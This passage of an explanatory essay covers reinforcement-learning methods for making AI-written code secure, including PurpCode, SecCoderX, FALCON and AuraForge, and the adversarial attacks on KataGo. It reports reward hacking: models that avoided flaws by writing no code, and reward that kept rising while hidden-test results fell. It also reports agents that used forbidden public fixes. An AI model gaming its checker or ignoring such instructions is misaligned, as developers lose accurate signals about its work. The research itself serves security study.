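γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With one step per day and γ = 0.99, a 90-day simulation can miss up to 40% of the largest possible difference. A one-year simulation can miss at most 2.5%, but that is because this γ gives almost no weight to harm a year away. Harm after four years, the average lifetime of the open-source flaws described earlier, would count for less than a millionth as much as the same harm today. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long, complicated chains of events.

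### Rewarding programs that survive an attack

Software has an advantage over shopping advice, because a computer can run a program and attack it within minutes. The usual training loop has three steps:

1. The model receives a programming task and writes several programs.
2. A checker scores each program for whether it works and whether it is secure.
3. Training makes the programs that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

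GRPO, a common method, calculates this push by subtracting the group's average score from a program's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the score is for working and half for security. Four programs all work, but only two resist the attack, so they score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the two secure programs get a push of +1 and the two vulnerable ones get −1. With only a functional test, all four would have scored the same and the model would have learned nothing about security.

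If all four programs are vulnerable, they also score the same, and the model again learns nothing. This could be a serious obstacle on tasks like the 252 for which no model tested by Wu and colleagues wrote a working, secure program. Each model had only one attempt, so some might occasionally succeed with more, but rewards can't reinforce a choice that a model never makes.

### When the model learns to satisfy the checker

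In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru to score the security of models' answers, and the models learned to avoid vulnerabilities by writing no code. The researchers then changed the reward so that only an answer containing secure code got full marks. A refusal still earned 0.8, because some of the requests were malicious and the model needed to refuse them.

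The trained model's results depended heavily on the grading method. On CodeLMSec, which another static analyser grades, a 14-billion-parameter model's share of secure answers rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. On the Python part of CWEval, which also runs each program to see whether it works, the score rose only from 48% to 52%. All the reported scores on that part are multiples of 4%, which suggests that it has 25 tasks and that the gain was one task.

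CodeGuru also missed many known flaws. It confirmed a vulnerability in only 1,934 of 8,005 samples (24%) from a public database. The researchers built their training tasks from confirmed samples, so the tasks left out the flaws that CodeGuru missed.

Security training can also make a model's programs work less well. Wu, Du and colleagues measured this for two earlier methods in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026). On one 7-billion-parameter model, the average functionality score fell from 57% to 40% with one method and 37% with the other. Their own method, SecCoderX, kept functionality at 56% and raised average security from 48% to 54%. It preserved functionality by also rewarding programs that stayed close in length and structure to what the model would have written before training.

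Staying close to the old program makes some flaws hard to fix, because they need a redesign. When the researchers removed the reward for similar structure, security rose by another two points, but functionality fell by more than five.

SecCoderX's judge, a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities, missed about 19% of vulnerable programs in tests, and about two in five of its alarms were false. Its input must also specify which type of weakness to look for, and the training tasks covered 24 types. On CWEval, the combined score for security and functionality rose by only 1.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and fell slightly for one of the other two.

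*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) audited three older methods and found larger problems. It found that static analysers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the supposedly secure programs did not work. With prompts written to undermine the methods, only 3% to 17% of programs were both secure and functional.

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried a reward that depends on real attacks. In their system, FALCON, an AI attacker writes small scripts that feed hostile input to the program being tested. The system rejects scripts that fake a success, for example by carrying out the forbidden operation themselves. It runs the rest and checks what the program did, such as which commands it executed. During training, a program loses its security reward only if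 an attack causes a violation that fixed rules can recognise.

The researchers trained two small models with different security rewards and graded them with tests that had played no part in the reward:

| Security reward | Secure and working, 3-billion-parameter model | Secure and working, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
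| Static analyser and learned judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON's attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Every model improved on its own reward. But when the smaller model trained with the static analyser or the learned judge alone, its results on the hidden tests eventually got worse while its reward kept rising. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. Combining the two did not help, but adding FALCON's attacks to either one did, and the larger model then scored 71% and 77%.

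FALCON still rewards code with flaws that its attacks miss. It also counts a program as secure if no attack ran properly. The researchers chose this rule so that training would not penalize correct code. FALCON's fixed rules cover 33 catalogued weakness types. Le and colleagues warn that reusing the same attacks throughout training may teach the model to resist only those attacks.

In the opening example, suppose such training removes every flaw that the attacks can detect, and that these make up 70% of all flaws. The number of flawed programs then falls from 20 a day to six, or from 1,800 to 540 over 90 days. But the attacks cannot detect the remaining flaws, so people may take longer than 90 days to find them.

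### Learning from past vulnerabilities

A flaw that took years to surface can still become a training task. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 679 tasks from past fixes in 344 open-source projects. For each task, they removed the affected feature from the project and prepared a request for it that did not reveal the old flaw. AI agents then rebuilt the feature, given either a general security reminder or task-specific hints. Each program had to pass functional tests and withstand an attack based on the old flaw.

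The projects' own security tests were often a poor training signal because they rejected secure programs. Suppose a website has to stop visitors from inserting hostile code into a page. One program might rewrite the dangerous characters and another might delete them. Both are safe, but a test that checks for the rewritten characters will fail the second. The researchers compared the human-written tests with AI-written ones that checked only whether the attack worked. Both rejected about 98% of vulnerable programs, but the human-written tests also rejected 16.7% of secure ones, against 2.8% for the AI-written tests. On 33 of 183 tasks, the human-written tests rejected every secure program, so a model trained with them would never have received a reward for security on those tasks.

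Human-written tests could also be too narrow. They accepted 30 vulnerable programs, 23 of them because the test covered only one input or one route through the code.

Another problem with using old fixes is that they are often public. In 16% of 5,174 runs on an earlier benchmark, agents found and used the original fix, although their instructions forbade it. Rewarding those runs would have taught a model to look up answers. The researchers therefore deleted each project's history and blocked internet access during the tasks.

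They then trained a small model to imitate a larger model's successful solutions. On 186 Python tasks, the share of programs that worked rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9% (from four tasks to 11). Most of the second increase came from better programming in general. If the proportion of working programs that were secure had stayed the same, the second figure would still have risen to about 4.6%.

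Such training can use only the flaws that somebody found, made public and fixed. It leaves out flaws in private software, flaws that developers fixed without announcing them, and contract disputes settled confidentially. Human programmers introduced most of the recorded flaws, often years ago, so these may not match the mistakes that current AI systems make. Records of actual attacks are more relevant to harm, but they are far fewer because attackers exploit only a minority of flaws.

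#### Patterns and principles

A model that studies a fix may learn to block one attack without learning why it worked. With the ZIP unpacker, it could learn to reject file names that contain "..", but the principle is that no file may end up outside the chosen folder, whatever its name. The J.Crew blocker had the same weakness, because it stopped transfers to one kind of subsidiary but still allowed them to another.

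*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system has N possible attacks, and each search turns up one of them at random, including ones that developers have already fixed. If each repair stops only the attack found, the expected number of searches needed to stop them all is

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N).

For 100 attacks this is about 519. But if the attacks fall into five equal families and each repair stops a whole family, it drops to about 11.

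AI repairs often stop only the attack that prompted them. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests in which an AI attacker tried again after an AI defender changed a program's code. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds with such changes. In one round, the original exploit failed when tested, but the attacker read the repair and found a way around it. The same agents continued from round to round, so the rounds were not independent, and they tested repairs to programs rather than training. Still, a model trained on such repairs would learn from many incomplete ones.

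### What happened when KataGo trained against its attackers

The longest series of experiments on training against a changing opponent comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. It learned mostly by playing against itself, so it faced an opponent of its own strength throughout training.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The first led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, although amateur players could easily beat it.

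The researchers completely blocked the trick with a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result. A constraint on what a model may write can similarly remove a whole class of flaws. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against the unprotected KataGo at a superhuman setting, and human experts learned to use it.

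In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the cyclic attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. But when they retrained that attacker against the new version, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, its win rate rose from zero to 92%. The new attack was a slight variation on the old one. Another attacker used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

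The researchers next ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. With a moderate amount of search, the final defender won more than 90% of games against all the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then trained a new attacker that had not been part of those rounds. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Changing the design of KataGo's neural network did not solve the problem either.

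Most of the successful attacks still used a ring of stones. People can easily explain the danger to a beginner, who can then recognise rings of other shapes. KataGo trained on many examples and learned to handle those, but it did not learn the general idea.

The training made attacks harder. When the final defender searched 4,096 steps per move, the fresh attacker won only 4% of games, compared with 97% for the original cyclic attack on the original KataGo. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps, so deeper search was not a reliable defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest training on a much larger variety of attacks. The main obstacle is computing power, since finding attacks took 18 times as much of it as learning to resist them.

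Since then, no published defence of KataGo seems to have withstood a newly trained attacker. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports a similar cycle, in which AI agents took turns attacking and defending a humanoid robot. The defender learned to ignore sensor readings that drifted too far, and a later attacker kept the drift just below the limit. The defended robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 runs with attacks that had stopped the undefended robot.

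### Does the protection carry over to new attackers?

Go differs from programming in ways that could make either one harder to defend. KataGo's attackers could play against a fixed version of the program as often as they liked and needed to find only one weakness. An attacker who targets AI-written software usually faces a particular program, which its developers can repair or even prove safe in some respects. But Go has a small set of legal moves and clear rules about who has won, while software can fail in ways that nobody has defined.

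Most of the coding studies measured whether training carried over to new tests, which is easier than carrying over to new attackers. FALCON's hidden tests, for example, came from people who could not search the trained model for remaining weaknesses.

PurpCode came closer to a real contest. Five university teams attacked an 8-billion-parameter version, and the researchers later replayed 1,000 of those conversations to a version four times larger. The larger version gave secure answers in 77.6% of the coding cases, compared with 57.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, which the teams had not targeted. But the teams had no chance to adapt to the larger version, and CodeGuru, the analyser that graded the answers, had also graded the model's answers in training.

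A stronger test would copy the last step of the KataGo experiments. Developers would leave some weakness types out of training, finish training the model, and then train an attacker on the programs it writes. If the attacker needed much more computing power than it did before the security training, the protection would have carried over to new attacks, whereas a similar amount would mean the model had learned little beyond the attacks it had already seen.
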